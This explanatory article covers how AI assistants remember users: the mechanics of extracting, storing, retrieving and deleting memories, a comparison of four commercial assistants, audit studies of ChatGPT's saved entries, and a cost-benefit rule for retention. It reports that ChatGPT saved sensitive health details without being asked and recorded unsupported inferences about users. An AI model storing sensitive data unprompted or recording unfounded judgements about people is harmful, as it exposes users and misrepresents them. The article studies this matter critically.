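# What AI assistants should remember about their users

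## What does it mean for an assistant to remember its user?

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini answer requests with a large language model, a neural network trained to produce text. In the first versions, nothing carried over between conversations, so a user who explained a food allergy on Monday had to explain it again on Tuesday. The main assistants now keep information about a user from one conversation to the next, a feature their makers call memory. Memory saves users from repeating themselves, but it also gives each company a growing written record of its users, much of it not in the users' own words. People disagree about what that record should include and who should decide.

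A model almost never learns about a person by talking to them, although the word "memory" suggests that it does. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (Loomba and Leong, 2026), an explainer for the law firm ZwillGen, points out that a model's parameters, the billions of numbers fixed in training, do not change when a user tells it something. The application around the model saves text about the user, and in a later conversation it gives the model some of that text along with the new request. Everything the model receives in this way is its context. Even within a single chat, the application typically sends the earlier messages, or a summary of them, with each new one. Without the saved text, the model would answer someone who has used it for two years the same way it answers a new user.

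### One remark, five steps

Suppose that on Saturday 5 December a user asks for packing advice and adds: "I'm vegetarian, and I'm flying to Lisbon on Friday."

The system first has to extract something from the remark. Langdock, a workplace assistant, publishes its criteria: an explicit request to remember, usefulness in future conversations, and help in personalising later replies. The diet easily meets these criteria, but the flight is useful for only a week. According to The Decoder's *Mistral integrates MCP support and memory in Le Chat*, the French company Mistral set out to save relevant information and ignore fleeting information, which would mean keeping the diet and dropping the flight. A system that keeps the flight must change "Friday" to 11 December, because a week later "Friday" will mean a different date.

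During extraction, a system can also mistake who a statement is about or how seriously the user meant it. Loomba and Leong imagine a user with a gluten allergy who asks for a bakery for a friend who loves sponge cake, and a careless system that concludes the user's allergy has gone. Grush (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude quietly get worse over time*, describes running a mock stock-market exercise with an assistant and making clear that it was for fun. Almost six months later, when Grush was planning real investments, the assistant reported how much one of the pretend holdings had gained.

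The system then stores the two facts. It may write each as a memory entry, a short statement such as "is vegetarian" or "flies to Lisbon on 11 December 2026", or it may work both into a user profile, a running summary that it rewrites as conversations accumulate. Either way, the stored text is a paraphrase. In *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you*, Ellis (2026) describes telling Gemini in Afrikaans about having two cats and later finding the fact recorded in English.

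Retrieval selects which stored items the model sees in a given conversation. The simplest method is to load everything every time, which works while the store is small. Larger stores need a search, often using embeddings. A separate model turns each stored text and the new request into a list of numbers, and the system picks the texts whose numbers are closest to those of the request. This tends to find texts on similar subjects, so it can miss a relevant entry on a different subject. For example, a question about dinner in Lisbon will probably retrieve the entry on the user's diet, but a question about vitamin capsules may not, even though many capsules contain gelatine, which the diet may exclude.

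The model then uses what it has received, for example by leaving meat out of recipes for a user who doesn't eat it. ChatGPT may also add a remembered location or diet to a web search for restaurants, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. At this step, a memory entry is just more text in the context, and the model can overlook it or give it too much weight.

Deleting the remark is harder than it looks because it is now stored in several places. OpenAI advises users who want it gone from ChatGPT to delete both the saved memory and the chat where it first appeared, then check the summary, files and connected apps. Ellis tried a smaller deletion in Gemini by typing an instruction to remove the fact about the cats. Gemini could no longer answer how many cats there were, but it still had a record that Ellis had changed something about cats. Auditing is needed to determine how much a deletion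 removes.

### Where the information sits

A person can read memory entries one at a time and correct a wrong one. But the entries leave out the surrounding conversation, including any sign that the user was joking. A profile keeps facts connected, but its wording changes with each rewrite, so a sentence the user approved in March may be gone or different by June.

Chat-history recall leaves old conversations as they were and searches or summarises them when a new request requires it, without storing any separate statement. The first version of Claude's recall worked this way. An Anthropic spokesperson told the technology site BGR that Claude would search only when a user asked and would not build a user profile (*Claude AI Can Now Search And Reference Past Conversations*). Recall preserves the original words, and it makes every old conversation a possible source, including those the user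 has forgotten.

Agents, which are assistants that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, also keep notes in files. The documentation of a small coding tool from TuringWorks describes a simple example. The agent keeps its notes, such as a user's preference for short commit messages, in one text file, and the whole file is loaded into the model's instructions before the first message of the next session. The file should stay under about 2,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process, because the application resends it at every turn. Gemini's task agent also saves text files and code on a remote computer, and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) warns that these can contain sensitive details from connected apps. Users delete them in the task settings, which are separate from the page that shows what Gemini remembers.

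A remark can also last in a model's weights, or parameters, if the company trains a later model on users' chats. Training on the remark slightly changes a vast number of weights, which countless other texts also affect, so no single place in the model holds the word "vegetarian". A user cannot read the part of the weights that concerns them, and the company cannot simply delete it. The company would have to train again without the remark or use approximate "unlearning" methods, whose success is difficult to confirm. One passing comment may leave no recoverable trace, but that is also hard to prove. By contrast, staff can search, correct and erase saved text, which Loomba and Leong compare to a conventional database of personal information.

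Information an assistant remembers about a user can also be used to train models. OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models while the relevant setting is on. According to Mistral's *What is the Memories feature?*, the company treats memories that appear in prompts like any other prompt and may train on them unless the user opts out. Deleting a memory later does not change a model that has already finished training.

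### Four assistants in late 2026

The table is based on OpenAI's and Google's current help pages, Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, and Mistral's *Memories*. The default listed for Gemini comes from The Decoder's *Google rolls out Gemini memory in Europe*.

| Assistant | When it stores | Default | Narrower scope | What the user can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
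| ChatGPT | Continual updates to a summary; separate entries in the older design | Improved memory off in regulated workspaces; no default stated for personal accounts | Project-only memory | A summary or a list of entries, and sources under some replies |
| Claude | During the chat, by topic | On for Free, Pro and Max plans; off for Team and Enterprise | Separate memory for each project | Every topic, and links to past chats it cites |
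| Gemini | Insights generated from saved chats | On at the European launch | A switch for single chats, for some users | An editable summary, for eligible users |
| Mistral's Vibe (Memories) | During the chat, on request or automatically | Off until the user enables it | No project memory described | Every entry, newest first |

ChatGPT has two memory designs. Improved memory maintains a broad summary, while legacy saved memories keep an explicit list, and some users can switch between them. Depending on plan and region, ChatGPT can also draw on files and connected apps such as Gmail. OpenAI acknowledges that the summary may omit details and that the sources under a reply may not show every factor behind it. So reading the whole summary doesn't show a user everything that could shape an answer.

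Anthropic changed how Claude's memory works in 2026. The older version, which the company still documents for Enterprise customers, rewrites a synthesis of the user's chats every 24 hours and supplies it to every new conversation outside a project. The new version saves topics as the user types, so if a deadline moved this morning, the next chat already has the correct date. It leaves out sensitive subjects such as health unless the user opts in. Deleting a conversation removed its material from the old synthesis, but the new topics remain until the user removes them separately. Paying users can also have Claude search past chats, a separate function that shows each search as a step in the conversation.

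Google added a Memory summary to Gemini in November 2026. Keverenge (2026) reported in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* that it sorts what Gemini has gathered about a user into background, relationships, work, interests and preferences, and keeps a history of changes. It is officially for adults in the United States with a paid plan, though Keverenge and Ellis each opened it in a browser on a free account abroad. Gemini used to show users a plain list of their memories, but according to Grush, an activity log had largely replaced it by August 2026. Users can also ask Gemini what it remembers, though Ellis found the answers inconsistent and sometimes incomplete.

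Mistral's rules for Memories are the most restrained of the four on inference, because the company designed the feature to save what users state and never what the system infers about them. But on 22 September 2026, Mistral began to merge the separate chat and work modes of its assistant, Vibe (formerly Le Chat), and a feature called Knowledge replaces Memories in the merged product. In describing that product, Mistral says only that Knowledge stores "a broader range of information", and it is unclear whether the rule against inference carries over.

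All four companies also offer some form of temporary chat, which the user sets in advance to leave nothing in memory. Anthropic and Mistral call it incognito. These chats can still remain on the company's servers. Google keeps a temporary chat for 72 hours, and owners of Claude Team and Enterprise accounts can export their members' incognito chats. Google has also kept chats held with history switched off, a related setting, for 72 hours, but will keep them for around two months under an update covered by McNeal (2026) in *Google now lets Gemini users opt out of AI training*. If a ChatGPT user saves a temporary chat, it becomes an ordinary one that memory can draw on.

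### From research programs to portable profiles

Programs kept facts about their users long before AI chatbots did. In 1979 the computer scientist Elaine Rich described Grundy, a program that recommended novels using a model of each reader. In 2021 Facebook researchers released BlenderBot 2.0, a chatbot that saved facts from its conversations and used them in later sessions.

OpenAI introduced memory to a mass-market assistant in February 2024, with saved memories that would spare users from repeating information. *A Durable Synthesis of You* (Gaertner, 2026) traces how the pitch for memory grew from there. Google followed in November 2024 with "Saved info", which it presented as a user manual that the user designs. Gemini's paid version gained recall across past chats on 13 February 2025, as announced in *Reference past chats for more tailored help with Gemini Advanced* (Citron, 2025), and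 ChatGPT gained it on 10 April. Recall gave the assistant access to everything a person had ever typed to it, beyond what they had decided to tell it through Saved info.

Memory then became portable. Mistral's Memories let users import their ChatGPT memories when it launched in September 2025. Google added imports in March 2026, following a method Anthropic had used. According to The Decoder's *Google's new Gemini update makes it easy to import memories*, the user copies a prompt into the old assistant, which writes a summary of what it has stored, and then pastes that summary into Gemini. Users can also move whole chat histories as a file of up to 5 GB. Only text moves between the assistants, yet a profile written by one company's model works immediately in a rival's. This is good evidence that an assistant can remember a user without any change to its model.

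### Storing and using

Each of these designs involves deciding what to store and when to use it. Mistral's *Make Memory work for you* (2025) separates these two decisions, describing an assistant that saves automatically but always shows the user when it recalls something, with a link to the source. ChatGPT's controls also separate them. A temporary chat reads existing memories but saves no new ones. The option "Don't mention this again" reduces future references to a fact without removing the original source.

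Decisions about what to store and what to use fail in different ways. A system has to choose what to store before anyone knows what the user will ask next month, so it will sometimes keep the details of a flight to Lisbon and lose something that mattered. It chooses what to use after seeing the request, which should be easier, but a correct entry can still make the response worse. For example, "is vegetarian" is worth storing on almost any view. It helps when the user wants dinner for one, but gets in the way when the same user is booking a steakhouse for a client.

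## What do assistants store today, and who decides?

A fact such as "is vegetarian" enters an assistant's memory when the company allows that kind of fact, the user mentions it and the system selects it. Companies publish some of what they allow, but what their systems select is harder to find out. The best evidence comes from entries that ChatGPT saved for real users.

### The published rules

The long public documents on how AI models should behave are little help here. OpenAI's Model Spec describes the model, while memory belongs to the product around it, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). Anthropic publishes Claude's core system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a user's first message. When the programmer Simon Willison asked Claude about a rule missing from that prompt, Claude listed further blocks of instructions that Anthropic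 does not publish there, including notes on memory. A model can misdescribe its own instructions, but Claude's memory rules seem to be outside the published prompt.

The remaining sources are help pages and product announcements. According to OpenAI's memory FAQ of January 2026, ChatGPT could save useful details without being asked, but OpenAI had trained it not to save sensitive information unless the user explicitly requested it. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) documents the FAQ in screenshots. It also cites a leaked copy of ChatGPT's system prompt from 2025, which lists race, religion and health as sensitive and rules out saving trivial or short-lived facts.

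OpenAI's current help page does not repeat that limit, though the training may not have changed. OpenAI now warns that sensitive information can appear in memory if a user shares it, and suggests a temporary chat without personalisation for anyone who wants to avoid this. It is stricter with healthcare organisations, telling them not to enter patients' health information when using improved memory, because the contract that covers such data under US law does not extend to the feature.

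Anthropic's opt-in rule for sensitive subjects is clearer. Its *Release notes* date the setting, "Include sensitive topics in memory", to 25 August 2026, and give health and beliefs as examples. The announcement, *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, recommends the setting to people who are tired of explaining those topics again. The setting covers the whole group of topics, while OpenAI's January rule allowed one fact at a time, when the user asked. A user who turns on Anthropic's setting so that Claude remembers a nut allergy may later find that it has also saved a religious belief.

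The headings in Gemini's Memory summary don't limit what goes under them. Health information can also reach Gemini from outside the chat. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) points out that a health question may be combined with data from the user's calendar, email or files.

Mikhail Parakhin, who used to run Microsoft's search engine Bing, recalled that the team first planned to let users see and edit their profiles, but hid the profiles after users objected to descriptions such as "Has narcissistic tendencies" (quoted in Willison, 2025). This is one person's recollection of an early product, so it is weak evidence about Microsoft's assistant today. But it points to a gap in rules that restrict storage by subject, because a ban on storing information about health or religion might not cover an unflattering judgement of someone's character.

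### What ChatGPT saved

To compare rule with practice, Dash and colleagues recruited 80 regular ChatGPT users through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. The participants used this right to obtain their ChatGPT histories, then donated them to the study. At the time, ChatGPT wrote its memory entries with an internal tool named "bio", which left a trace in the history each time it ran. The researchers used those traces to recover the text of each entry and the user message just before it. They found 2,050 entries in 65 of the 80 histories.

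Only 84 of the entries, or 4%, followed a message containing a phrase such as "remember", "note that" or "save". Dash and colleagues therefore conclude that the system added the other 96% without being asked. But a keyword search misses requests such as "from now on, call me Sam" and wrongly counts a question about how to save money. The phrases they list are in English, though 30 of the 65 people mostly used other languages.

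Zaman and Hoque's larger audit suggests that these mistakes don't matter much. They examined 7,051 entries from 766 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, searched for requests in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, and allowed for misspellings. They still classed 95% of entries as started by the system. OpenAI described the same feature differently in *Dreaming*, its June 2026 announcement of a new memory design, writing that saved memories had "relied on strong cues", such as an instruction to remember a trip. A plain statement like "I'm vegetarian" may also count as a strong cue, but instructions were rare in the audit.

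### Personal, sensitive and psychological entries

Dash and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o label every entry using the GDPR's definitions. It labeled 28% of them as containing personal data, most often names. The legal figure is probably higher, because the GDPR counts any information relating to an identifiable person as personal data. By that definition, even "is vegetarian" is personal data if it is stored in an identifiable person's account.

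The model also labelled 7% of entries, 151 in all, as special-category data, which EU law protects more strictly. Health accounted for 61% of these, sexual orientation for 10% and philosophical belief for 8%. Memory contained some special-category data for 54% of people and health information for 35%.

These results seem to conflict with OpenAI's rule against saving sensitive information unasked. Even if all 84 requested entries had been about sensitive subjects, 67 of the 151 sensitive entries would have been saved without a request. But some entries may predate the version of the rule that the researchers captured, and the labels are rough. When two of the researchers labelled 100 English entries by hand, they agreed with each other 88% of the time and with the model only 74% of the time. These figures are averages over both kinds of label, so they don't show how reliable the rarer one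 is. The 7% could be several points too high or too low.

Zaman and Hoque report a far higher figure for health, 41% of entries, but they define health data very broadly. Most of that 41% is a person's age, gender or job, which they count as health data when it gives background to a medical question. Their labels also conflict. The model they used gave 5,760 of the 7,051 entries the lowest risk score, which was meant only for text with no personal health data, so at least 1,608 entries must have received both that score and a health label. Symptoms and stigmatised conditions, such as mental illness or addiction, make up 3.7% of their entries. Health data appears in about 4.5% of entries in Dash and colleagues' sample. The two samples come from different countries and the researchers used different labels, so the rough agreement between 3.7% and 4.5% is more informative than either study's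 headline number.

Even a small share of entries can include some very private ones. Zaman and Hoque describe an entry about a user's treatment for opioid addiction, with identifying details changed for publication. They also found a persistent cough and an evening fever recorded as if they were lasting facts about the person.

Dash and colleagues found psychological information in 52% of entries. The model's labels were more dependable for this category, matching human labels 93% of the time. It covers anything about what a person wants, intends, feels, believes, knows or perceives, and even figures of speech, such as a user's description of their hair as "looking like a basket of bananas". Wishes, preferences and goals appear in 38% of all entries, roughly as one would expect from a feature designed to remember preferences. Emotions appear in about 7%, including a fear of failure over career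 decisions and a user's loneliness despite having friends and family. Neither example would necessarily count as special-category data.

### Did the users really say it?

On average, 84% of the words in each memory entry appeared somewhere in the user's history. The study reports this as 84% of entries being grounded in what the user had said, which is a broader claim. The history also included earlier memory entries, so an old mistake could count as support for a new one. The average falls to 47% when each entry is compared only with the message that triggered it.

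A saved memory can also share words with the user's message and still be a wrong inference. One user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana." That may well be true, but the user could have been choosing music for someone else.

A better test had GPT-4o judge whether each entry followed from the user's history. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as reasonable inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Humans checked 50 of these ratings and agreed with about 94% of them. Some ratings were too low because ChatGPT had drawn on uploaded files that GPT-4o could not see. The paraphrases seem mostly faithful, but the weakly supported and unsupported entries average nearly three per person, and a user would have to read the whole list to find them.

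### An older system and an unusual sample

Participants needed to have had at least 100 conversations with ChatGPT, so they had probably built up more stored entries than casual users. They also had to give researchers their entire chat history. People with the most sensitive chats may have refused, which would make the figures for health and other private matters too low. Nearly three quarters of the participants were men, and almost all lived in Europe or the United States.

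The bigger problem is that improved memory has replaced saved entries as ChatGPT's default. OpenAI builds its summary with a background process called dreaming, which works through many conversations at once. An early version of dreaming had been running alongside saved entries since April 2025. The donated entries do not include what it produced, so even then they were only part of what ChatGPT remembered. A sentence in the summary may draw on dozens of chats, so it no longer makes much sense to ask which message triggered an entry.

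What assistants store has also become harder to check. According to Zaman and Hoque, by September 2026 the standard data export no longer seemed to contain memory entries. They found no memory field in exports from Claude or Gemini either. To repeat the study on today's assistants, researchers would need another way to get the data.

### Does it matter who starts an entry?

The 96% figure measures who starts an entry, but Dash and colleagues treat it as a sign that control is shifting from the user to the system. Control depends on whether users know about an entry and can change or refuse it, and the figure would still be 96% if every participant had read and approved every entry. A simpler reading is that ChatGPT took notes without being told to, as people expect a human assistant to do and as OpenAI's FAQ told users it might.

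Interviews suggest that many users don't know what assistants remember about them. For *AI Never Forgets*, a paper for the CHI conference on human-computer interaction, Chen, Molina and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 ChatGPT users about its memory. Most were unpleasantly surprised by what it had remembered, and they wanted memory to be easier to see and control. Their surprise counts against the idea that users knowingly agreed to have the assistant take notes. But 20 interviews can't show how common this reaction is, and the interviewees may have been surprised more by what the entries said than by who chose to save them. They also saw ChatGPT's memory as more accurate than a person's, which gives them little reason to check it for mistakes.

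The same interviewees thought that memory helps to build a relationship. Other users, interviewed for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), valued not having to repeat themselves, especially in long or complex tasks. (RAG is a method of retrieving stored text for a model.) Some said that companionship often outweighed their worries about privacy. Interviewees with technical backgrounds feared that a system could identify them by combining facts that were harmless separately.

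Many of these users managed memory by deciding what to tell the assistant. They shared coding formats, writing habits and study notes, and kept certain private subjects out of the chat. But this habit can weaken as an assistant seems more familiar. *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026) is based on interviews with users of AI companions, chatbots designed for friendship or romance. Many told their companions more over time, partly because the companions remembered them. One participant was more careful with ChatGPT, calling it "the very intelligent box that I put information into".

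Someone who hides a symptom from an assistant gets worse advice about it. Dash and colleagues built Attribution Shield, a tool that suggests less personal wording before the user sends a message. For example, it suggests replacing "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" with a general question about strategies for quitting. In a test on about 36 messages, two of the researchers judged that the answers remained useful around nine times in ten. Rewording suits general questions, but a person who needs advice on their own test results has to share them.

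Zaman and Hoque propose showing a short notice in the chat just after the system saves something, with a button to undo it. ChatGPT already had a "memory updated" notice, but it did not appear every time in their trials. With a reliable notice, the system would still initiate nearly every entry, but the user could refuse each one. A notice would be harder to add to a summary that the system rewrites in the background, because the user may have left the conversation long before the text changes.

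## What is worth remembering?

A user who can undo memory entries still has to decide which ones are worth keeping, and so does a system that writes nearly all of them unprompted. Langdock's criteria are based mainly on whether a fact will be useful in later conversations. But a useful fact may not be worth storing if it is easy to ask for again, soon out of date, uncertain, or dangerous if it leaks.

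How likely a fact is to matter again depends on the person as well as the fact. A diet matters to someone who asks for recipes every week and hardly at all to someone who only wants help with spreadsheets. Asking again usually takes a few seconds, but somebody has to think of asking. *With AI Agents, 'Memory' Raises Policy and Privacy Questions* (Frazier and Joseph, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a user who tells an AI agent to forget a peanut allergy, forgets having done so, and months later has the agent order lunch. The order includes a spring roll with peanut sauce, and the user ends up in hospital.

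Facts also differ in how long they stay true. *MMAG* (Zeppieri, 2025) separates lasting traits from events tied to particular dates, and both from working notes that a system can discard once a task ends. *Fortunate Recall* (2026) gives each category of personal fact its own rate of decay. It warns that these rates rest on assumptions about how people's lives change, which may not hold in every culture.

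An assistant should be more hesitant to store what it has only inferred than what users tell it directly. For example, it might infer that someone likes Nirvana because they asked for similar bands. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) reports that inferences that raised privacy concerns often made answers worse too, because they misrepresented people or treated a passing situation as permanent. An explicit request to remember something removes most of this doubt. It is also good evidence that the fact will matter later, since users usually know their own plans better than a model can predict them.

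### A simple rule

One inequality can show how these considerations trade off. It is only an illustration. An assistant keeps an item if

p × b × v(t) > q × h

Here p is the chance that the item will be useful later, b is the benefit if it is, and v(t) is the chance that it is still true after time t. The assistant's initial confidence in the item is v(0). The chance of misuse is q, and h is the harm that misuse would do. The benefit b includes the effort saved by not asking again, which is small when asking is easy. A user's request to remember the item raises p and usually b.

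Weighing usefulness against exposure predates AI assistants. *A Utility-Theoretic Approach to Privacy in Online Services* (2014) looked for a small set of personal attributes that would help a service predict which website someone wanted, while keeping that person hard to identify.

The table applies the rule to four facts, using invented numbers. One unit of benefit or harm is the nuisance of retyping a sentence. Misuse covers leaks and the assistant raising a fact at the wrong moment.

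| Item | p | b | v(t) | q | h | p × b × v(t) | q × h | Keep? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peanut allergy | 0.6 | 200 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 500 | 114 | 5 | Yes |
| Trip, a week before | 0.8 | 5 | 0.95 | 0.002 | 100 | 3.8 | 0.2 | Yes |
| Trip, a month after | 0.02 | 5 | 0.95 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.095 | 0.2 | No |
| Hidden job search, personal account | 0.7 | 20 | 1 | 0.002 | 3,000 | 14 | 6 | Yes |
| Hidden job search, employer's account | 0.7 | 20 | 1 | 0.05 | 3,000 | 14 | 150 | No |
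| Break-up, mentioned in passing | 0.3 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 40 | 2.7 | 4 | No |
| Break-up, user asks to keep it | 0.9 | 15 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 40 | 12.15 | 2 | Yes |

The allergy has a large b because remembering it occasionally prevents a medical emergency. Even if the chance of misuse rose from 1% to 20%, the assistant should still remember the allergy. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) advises designers to set storage thresholds based on the consequences of each kind of failure. It contrasts a medical agent, which must not miss a drug allergy, with a casual chat assistant, where missing one is tolerable. But people mention allergies to general assistants too, so the threshold should depend more on the fact being stored than on the product.

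A week before the trip, the main danger of storing "flies to Lisbon on 11 December 2026" is that a stranger learns the user's home will be empty. A month after the trip, the entry is just as accurate, so v(t) has not fallen. But p has fallen sharply, and the entry can do little except clutter later answers.

The assistant should remember the job search in the user's personal account but not in an account run by their employer. If the chance that the search is still going halves every six months, even the personal account should drop the entry after about seven months, when that chance, v(t), falls below 0.43.

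A break-up that the user mentions once, while asking for a film to watch, falls just short of being worth remembering. The most likely misuse is that the assistant itself brings up the former partner at a bad time, such as when the user is planning a birthday party. If the user instead talks about the break-up most evenings and asks the assistant to remember it, nearly every number in the row changes.

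### Where the rule breaks down

The job search example also shows how much the decision to store a fact depends on numbers nobody has. If q is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, the expected harm is between 0.3 and 30, so it could be smaller or larger than the benefit of 14. Some harms are impossible to foresee when the assistant stores the fact. For example, a note about weekend climbing may matter years later in a dispute with an insurer. And q grows as an entry ages. Frazier and Joseph point out that the longer memories last, the more likely someone is to misuse, subpoena or steal them.

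The rule also applies to one item at a time, but facts that are harmless on their own can identify someone when combined. For this reason, *A Utility-Theoretic Approach to Privacy in Online Services* scores whole sets of attributes. Leaving out one item may protect less than it seems to. In an example from *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026), a paper on erasing what assistants remember, a model could still infer a user's location from two messages after two others were removed.

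The rule treats a false entry as worthless, but acting on one can do damage. If w is the cost of acting on a false item, the left side becomes

p × [b × v(t) − w × (1 − v(t))]

Even with no risk of misuse, the entry is then worth keeping only while v(t) is above w / (b + w). If a wrong entry does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the assistant needs to be more than 80% sure. This is why opposite facts deserve different standards of proof. Weak evidence is enough to record that a user is allergic to peanuts, because a mistake would make them miss a few good meals, but recording that a user has outgrown a peanut allergy takes stronger evidence, because a mistake could be fatal.

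An accurate memory can also harm the user. Frazier and Joseph describe an agent that notices a user often goes to the pub after long days of meetings and starts reserving a table, although the user is trying to drink less.

The harm often falls on someone other than the user. An entry about a break-up describes two people, and only one of them chose to use the assistant. Adding the former partner's harm to h would make the calculation fairer, but enough convenience for the user could still outweigh it, and the former partner never agreed to that trade. The company also gains from a more useful product, while users bear most of the harm from a leak.

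The rule can conflict with what the user wants. Applied to the numbers above, the rule would have the assistant keep an entry about a peanut allergy that the user has asked it to forget. A better response is to warn the user and then delete the entry. The rule can help a company choose defaults, but it gives no good reason to overrule the person the entry describes.

### The case for forgetting

In *Useful Void*, Mayer-Schönberger (2007) proposed making forgetting the default again, an argument he developed in the book *Delete* (2009). For most of history, forgetting was the default and remembering took effort, but cheap storage and easy search have reversed this.

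In a review of the book, the information scholar Blanchette separates an argument about power from one about time. The argument about power is that institutions that keep everything gain power over the people in their records, who may start to censor themselves. Schneier, in *Teaching Computers How to Forget*, quotes a concern from the 2007 paper that people will speak less freely if others can later combine their impulsive comments into a portrait of them. The argument about time is that people need to forget details to generalise, decide and change.

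Mayer-Schönberger's remedy, described in the 2010 Big Think interview *Should Information Have an Expiration Date?*, is an expiry date on every piece of information, except court records and other public documents. Users would choose the date when they save something and could change it later. Choosing a date would also remind them that most information loses value. Amazon, for example, has little use for what a customer wanted 15 months ago.

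Parsons, in a review of *Delete*, accepted the diagnosis but rejected the idea of laws that would build forgetting into every file format and operating system. Expiry dates may also be tedious for users to set. According to Blanchette, they were inspired by the warnings that websites show before storing cookies, the small files that let a site recognise a visitor. Frazier and Joseph use cookies as their example of a choice so tedious that many people accept everything. Assistants would do better to set sensible dates themselves and let users change them.

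The geographers Dodge and Kitchin (2007), in *'Outlines of a world coming into existence'*, wanted life-logs, continuous digital records of everything a person does, to imitate human forgetting. They argued that people need to be able to move on from their past, and that "forgetting allows forgiving". Details of a journey would fade over time, and the software would even alter some of them, recording a coffee at Starbucks when the person had gone to Caffè Nero. Fading would suit an assistant's memory, but deliberate errors could harm users, for example if the assistant changed a peanut allergy to a cashew allergy.

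*The Persistence and Transience of Memory* (Richards and Frankland, 2017) argues that the purpose of memory is to guide decisions, and that forgetting helps by weakening outdated information and keeping a few past events from counting for too much. In one experiment it reviews, researchers trained mice to find a platform in a water maze, then increased the growth of new neurons, which made the mice forget where the platform was. When the researchers moved the platform, these mice found it more efficiently than the others did. In models of decision-making, too, faster forgetting works best when the world changes quickly. In the rule above, this means v(t) falls faster for a job search than for an allergy.

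### Does a searchable store need to forget?

In a brain, an old memory can interfere with a new one. A searchable store can hold "lives in Leeds", dated 2024, beside "lives in Porto", dated 2026, and retrieve only the later entry. Richards and Frankland note that neural networks with external memory challenge the idea that holding on to old information must make new learning harder. They still see a case for discarding outdated information, however much a system can hold, because acting on it leads to bad decisions. But an assistant with a searchable store can often avoid those decisions by ignoring the old entry.

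A popular version of the argument has the same weakness. In *To grow, we must forget… but now AI remembers everything*, Chivavibul imagines a friend called Mary with a perfect memory, who keeps booking the same Italian restaurant and discourages sushi because of a remark from last year. Mary's mistake is to treat an old remark as a fixed preference. A friend with the same memory could mention the remark and suggest trying sushi again. Mayer-Schönberger describes people who cannot forget, many of whom suffer because memories of their mistakes constantly come to them unbidden. An entry that the system never retrieves does not trouble the user in that way, although an assistant that brings up old mistakes unasked might.

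The argument about power doesn't depend on comparing AI memory with brains. A court or a thief can obtain a stored text word for word, whereas a friend's memory of a confession fades and is hard to prove. In *Total Recall* (2009), the other book in Blanchette's review, Gordon Bell and Jim Gemmell defended recording everything. They answered fears of surveillance by saying that millions of individuals and private bodies, rather than a central authority, would control the recording equipment. That answer is much weaker for AI assistants, because a few companies hold the records of a great many people. *FSFM* (2026), a proposal for selective forgetting in AI agents, takes its design from biology, but its best reasons for deletion are security and privacy law. Evidence about human memory therefore mostly supports giving old information less weight, while the case for erasing it depends on who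 else could obtain it.

### Store little, or filter at use?

Storing little is safer because a leak can't be undone, whereas a user can repeat a forgotten fact. *Less Context, More Accuracy* (2026), which presents a memory system called Engram, acknowledges that such a store concentrates sensitive information. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* also calls storing every interaction verbatim "almost always wrong", because greetings and small talk make useful records harder to find.

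*MemFit* (Piehl and Ye, 2026) takes the opposite approach, storing every message word for word with its date and never merging, rewriting or deleting anything. The system also writes short summaries, but only to help find the original messages. If a user moves house, both addresses remain, and a later question about the address will tend to retrieve both in date order. Piehl and Ye object to choosing between such statements in advance, because a system cannot recover what it discards. *Fidelity Before Structure* (An, 2026) makes the same argument against extracting facts in advance, and reports that answers were more accurate when the system kept the original text.

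*From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) expresses the point in information theory:

I(A; Z) ≤ I(A; X)

X is the original conversation, Z is a compressed version of it, and A is the answer to a future question. I(A; X) measures how much X reveals about A. Compression can lose information about the answer but can't add any, so I(A; Z) ≤ I(A; X). If S is something the user wants to hide, such as the job search, then I(S; Z) ≤ I(S; X) for the same reason. Keeping the full text therefore preserves any information that could help answer the question, but also any that could expose the user.

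The two designs deal with different unknowns. Waiting for the question removes most of the uncertainty about p, because the system then knows what the user wants, but it doesn't reduce the chance of a leak, because someone who copies the store bypasses the filter. Piehl and Ye write that "deferring that choice costs nothing", which is true only if privacy doesn't count. They concede elsewhere that a store with no automatic deletion could retain sensitive information or malicious text that someone has planted.

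Other experiments support using only a small part of a user's history at a time. *Do Personalized LLMs Need the Whole Conversation?* (2026) matched the results of a full history with 5% of its text, and Engram did better than the full history with about an eighth of it. But both systems picked relevant passages out of a longer history, so the rest still has to be stored. Tests of this kind also mostly reward a system for finding a fact, with no penalty for having kept it. One exception is a set of cases in *Do Personalized LLMs Need the Whole Conversation?* where the user had asked the assistant to forget a preference. Even a short selection could include that preference, so the paper concludes that deletion must apply to the stored history itself.

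An assistant can treat different facts differently. It makes sense to store coding conventions and recipe notes and decide later when to use them, because it is hard to predict when they will be useful and exposing them would rarely hurt anyone. If a user is hiding a job search from their employer, it is safer to store nothing about it and have the user explain again. Storing memories on a local machine, as Engram can, also lowers the risk of a company-wide leak without making the entries less useful.

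### What a summary loses

A user profile takes up less space than the conversations it summarises and still reflects most of them. But according to *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory*, summaries tend to drop details that later questions often depend on: exact values, units, dates, negations, and options the user rejected. In An's example, a programmer asks for type hints (notes on what kind of data each part of a program handles) "everywhere". A summary reduces this to a preference for type hints and omits that the instruction had no exceptions.

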